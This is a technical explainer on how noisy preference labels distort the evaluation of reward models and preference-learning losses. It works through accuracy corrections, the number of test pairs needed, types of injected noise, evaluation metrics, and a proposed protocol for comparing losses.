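Researchers often test a reward model on held-out preferences from the same annotators who labelled the training data, so the test labels contain errors too. Suppose a random fraction ε of them is wrong. A model with a true accuracy of a agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

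a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

When ε is 0.25, a true accuracy of 80% is measured as 65%, and 82% is measured as 66%. Even a perfect model scores 75%. The better model still scores higher on average, but its lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.

Inverting the formula gives the true accuracy, but the result depends heavily on ε. A measured accuracy of 65% implies a true accuracy of 80% if ε is 0.25 and 75% if ε is 0.20. Comparisons between models are safer, because a wrong guess at ε changes the size of the estimated gap but not its sign.

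### How many test pairs does a 2-point gap need?

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) analyzes how label errors affect a comparison of two binary classifiers. The analysis applies to reward models, since choosing the better of two responses is a binary decision. Both models judge the same pairs. A pair counts +1 if only the better model agrees with the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if both make the same choice. The measured gap is the average of these numbers, and its expected value is (1 − 2ε)g, where ε is the label error rate and g is the true gap.

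If the models choose differently on a fraction d of the pairs, the variance per pair is close to d. An 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level then takes about

n = 7.85 d / [(1 − 2ε) g]²

test pairs. The table applies this to true accuracies of 80% and 82%.

| Test design | Pairs needed, ε = 0 | Pairs needed, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| same pairs, models differ on 10% | 2,000 | 7,800 |
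| same pairs, models err independently (differ on 31%) | 6,000 | 24,200 |
| different pairs for each model | 6,000 per model | 35,500 per model |

Two losses trained on the same data usually produce models that agree on most pairs, so the first row is the most realistic. Even then, 1,000 test pairs are too few. The measured gap would average 1 point with a standard error of 1 point, so the worse model would score higher about one time in six.

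Dorner and Hardt prove that collecting one label per test pair is best for any large enough budget, with exceptions such as when new pairs are expensive. At an ε of 0.25, taking the majority of three labels per pair cuts the error rate to 16%. The first row would then need about 4,100 pairs, but these would require 12,400 labels, compared with 7,800 for single labels. A small subset with two labels per pair is still useful, because agreement between annotators helps to estimate ε.

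### When noisy labels pick the wrong model

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one that studied ties, argue in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that developers can safely choose settings and stopping points with a noisy validation set. They assume that label errors depend only on the correct class and that the correct label is always the most likely one. Under these assumptions, a perfect classifier, if one exists, also has the highest expected accuracy on noisy labels. They calculate that with 1,000 labels, measured accuracy overstates its long-run value by at most 4.8 points with 99% probability. At an ε of 0.25, though, 4.8 measured points correspond to 9.6 points of true accuracy, so 1,000 labels are enough to reject a bad model but not to separate two similar ones.

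More data can't help if the errors are more common on the pairs where the better model is right. Suppose only the better model is right on 6% of pairs and only the worse one is right on 4%, so the true gap is 2 points. If 70% of the labels in the first group and 90% in the second are correct, Dorner and Hardt's formula gives a measured gap of

(2 × 0.7 − 1) × 6 − (2 × 0.9 − 1) × 4 = −0.8 points

The worse model wins, although most labels in both groups are correct.

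Noisy test labels could easily favour the worse loss. Suppose annotators tend to favour long responses, and a model trained with one loss learns this preference, while a model trained with another doesn't. On pairs where the longer response is worse, the second model is right but many test labels are wrong, so the first model scores higher. This may be why, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, plain cross-entropy did better on the original validation labels but led to worse language models. A majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because annotators who share a bias will often outvote those who label the pair correctly.

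Test loss is even less reliable than test accuracy. For a pair with a true margin of 4 and an ε of 0.2, a model that has learned the true margin has an expected cross-entropy of 0.86 on noisy labels, while one that has learned the compressed margin of 1.32 has an expected cross-entropy of 0.52. Choosing by noisy test loss therefore favours losses that reproduce the noise over those that correct for it.

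### Why the kind of injected noise matters

Many researchers deliberately add errors to the training labels so that they can test on the original labels. The result then depends on which errors they add. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels with seven levels, from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their loss learns six thresholds that divide the possible margins into seven intervals, one for each level, and training raises the probability of the recorded level.

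The experiment added two kinds of noise to the labels. "Shift" noise moves a label one level up or down with equal probability, but never past the end of the scale. "Random" noise replaces the label with one drawn uniformly from all seven levels. The table gives average scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The last column, calculated from the definition of random noise, shows how many of the labels that favoured one response now favour the other.

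| Share of labels altered | Shift noise | Random noise | Preferences reversed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 | 21% |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 | 32% |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 | 43% |

Shifting 75% of the labels did less harm than randomising 50% because shifting never reverses a preference. At most, it turns a label of +1 into a tie, so the reversal rate ε is zero throughout the shift column. When random noise replaces every label, 43% of preferences reverse, 43% keep their direction and the rest become ties, so the labels give a model nothing to learn from.

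The label shifts go up and down equally often, so they create hardly any consistent bias, although Afsharrad and colleagues call them systematic and suggest that the learned thresholds absorb them. Each score also seems to come from a single training run. Shifting all the labels gave a score 3.8 points higher than shifting 75%, which suggests that the fall from 0.843 to 0.808 could be due to chance. Afsharrad and colleagues tested only one loss under noise, so the results can't show that it resists errors better than pairwise cross-entropy.

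The type of noise can also change which method looks better. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) compares labeling the examples the model is least sure about with labeling examples picked at random. On a dataset of banknotes, picking the least certain examples led at every checkpoint after the start, under every kind and rate of noise. On a breast cancer dataset with a 30% error rate concentrated in difficult cases, it led at 13 of 20 checkpoints and finished 0.24 points behind, with a 95% interval from 1.33 behind to 0.91 ahead.

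### Artificial reversals and real mistakes

Most tests of robust losses reverse labels at random, but people probably make more mistakes on close pairs. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their theory. Which pairs are mislabeled matters even if the average error rate is the same. Suppose half the pairs have a true margin of 4 and half have a margin of 0.5. The table shows the margins that cross-entropy learns from unlimited labels when it fits each pair separately.

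| Errors, 20% on average | True margin of 4 | True margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every pair | 1.32 | 0.30 |
| 2% on clear pairs, 38% on close pairs | 3.25 | 0.12 |

Random reversals mainly make clear preferences look weaker. Errors concentrated on near-ties mainly make those pairs look even closer to ties, which leaves less for a robust loss to correct. Experiments with random reversals may therefore overstate how much a robust loss helps on human labels. They also omit bias shared across annotators, which neither a symmetric loss nor robust DPO can remove if most labels on a pair are wrong.

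Artificial errors also add to real ones. If 17% of the original labels are wrong, reversing 20% of all labels at random raises the error rate to 30%, and reversing 40% raises it to 43%. A column headed "0% reversed" would still have a 17% error rate, and a method that uses the injected rate as its ε can correct only for the injected errors.

A more direct test would be to have careful annotators relabel a random sample of real pairs, then train models with each loss, once on the old labels and once on the new ones. The improvement from relabelling would show how much harm the real errors do, and a robust loss should achieve part of that improvement using only the old labels. The sample has to be random because selecting pairs by the models' own margins, as Wang and colleagues did, finds suspicious labels efficiently but can miss errors that the models have learned to copy.

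### What each measure detects

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the better response higher. Kendall's τ adds no information if the test uses every pair in a candidate set and there are no ties, because τ is then twice the accuracy minus one. For example, a τ of 0.362 means that 68.1% of pairs are in the right order. Neither measure depends on the size of a mistake.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested this on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to find the best of four responses. The calibration error is the average gap between the model's Plackett-Luce probabilities and its accuracy. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. For example, a model that gives all four responses a probability of 25% is perfectly calibrated but can't identify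 the best one.

Some measures of confidence depend on the scale of the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues measured the gap between the two scores when a model ranked a pair wrongly. The gap averaged 3.83 with pairwise cross-entropy and 0.50 with their loss, which they describe as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. But dividing all of the first model's scores by 7.6 would produce the same reduction without changing any rankings. The fall in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, is better evidence.

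The most direct way to compare two losses is to train a language model on the scores from each reward model and compare the quality of the text the resulting models write. Best-of-N takes less compute. Each reward model picks the response it scores highest out of N, and the comparison is between the picked responses.

| Measure | Changes if all scores double? | Effect of random errors in the test labels |
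|---|---|---|
| pair accuracy | no | gaps shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ε |
| Kendall's τ | no | gaps shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ε |
| calibration | yes | favours compressed margins |
| text quality, best-of-N | no | none, but the judge can err |
| text quality, reinforcement learning | yes, unless β doubles too | none, but the judge can err |

For DPO, measuring the generated text is essential, as the repetitive output of the model trained on driving lists showed.

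### Do benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained model?

Several recent studies find that a reward model's benchmark accuracy only weakly predicts the performance of language models trained with it. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, the correlation between their accuracy and that performance was only 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22. When the score also covered the reasoning, the correlation on one of these benchmarks, HelpSteer3, was 0.95. The accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between 73% and 76%, which partly explains the weak correlation there. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so much of a three-point spread could be chance.

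*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended responses. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its benchmark, built around individual users' preferences, predicts the results of best-of-N and reinforcement learning much better than other benchmarks do.

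*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains why accuracy can mislead. In the simplest version of their model, reinforcement learning pushes a response up by its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, so an error on a response that the language model almost never writes has little effect.

Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a language model writes the accurate response A 1% of the time, the vague response C 50% of the time and the false response D 49% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.26. Training pushes A up by 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 and C up by 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, about 16 times as much, so the model may settle on vague answers for a long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives C a reward of 0, the average falls to 0.01, and training pushes A up by 0.0099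 and C down by 0.005. Pair accuracy would still count the tie between C and D as an error, even though it helps here.

Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that account for the harm of each mistake. Across the Llama, OLMo and Qwen model families, these usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak. The theory covers only a single prompt and a simple language model with exact gradients.

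### Repeating generation is not repeating training

SymPO's ten seeds varied only the generated responses, so Nishimori and colleagues' significance tests can show that one trained model writes better responses than another, but not that the same loss would win again after retraining.

Suppose retraining changes a model's win rate with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and generating new responses changes it with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging over ten generations reduces the generation noise to 0.3 points but leaves the retraining noise at 1.5. If we count only the generation noise, the difference between two models has a standard error of 0.45 points, and a 2-point lead looks too large to be chance. The actual standard error is 2.2 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Detecting a real 2-point lead reliably would take about ten training runs per loss. The choice of test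 prompts adds more uncertainty. Nishimori and colleagues used 1,024 prompts per dataset, so a win rate of 60% has a standard error of 1.5 points, though part of this cancels when all methods answer the same prompts.

### A protocol for comparing losses

1. **Give every loss the same number of tuning trials.** Using the same β and learning rate for every loss, as Nishimori and colleagues did, isn't equivalent, because those values may suit one loss better. Unequal numbers of trials create a bias too. If all settings were equally good and results varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 12 trials would beat the best of 3 by 0.8 points on average.

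2. **Tune on noisy labels and test on clean ones.** Developers rarely have clean validation labels, so a loss that needs them for tuning has an unrealistic advantage. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports test accuracy both at the checkpoint that noisy validation labels select and at the best checkpoint. The gap between the two is the cost of choosing with noisy labels.

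3. **Keep a noisy test set as well.** If a loss leads on the noisy test but not on the clean one, it may have learned the annotators' biases. The clean labels should come from people with more time or expertise, since more votes from the original annotators would repeat any bias they share.

4. **Vary the kind of error.** Useful conditions are the original labels, random reversals, errors concentrated on close pairs, and a bias towards longer responses. For each one, report the share of pairs reversed as well as the share of labels altered.

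5. **Test candidate sets of at least two sizes, such as K = 2 and K = 4.** Keep the annotators' total reading time equal, so that larger sets don't win just by using more labour.

6. **Retrain about ten times per loss after fixing the settings.** Use the same seeds and data orders for each loss and compare the results run by run. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* used 100 paired seeds, which is practical for small models. To estimate uncertainty from the test set, resample whole prompts.

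7. **Measure the generated text along with accuracy.** In reinforcement learning, tune β separately for each loss, because some losses produce larger reward differences than others.

Testing four losses with four kinds of error and two set sizes requires 320 final runs and, with 12 trials per combination, 384 tuning runs. Preference training in the SymPO experiments took 20 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. At that speed, all 704 runs would take about ten days on one such machine, plus the extra time for sets of four and for generating and judging responses.
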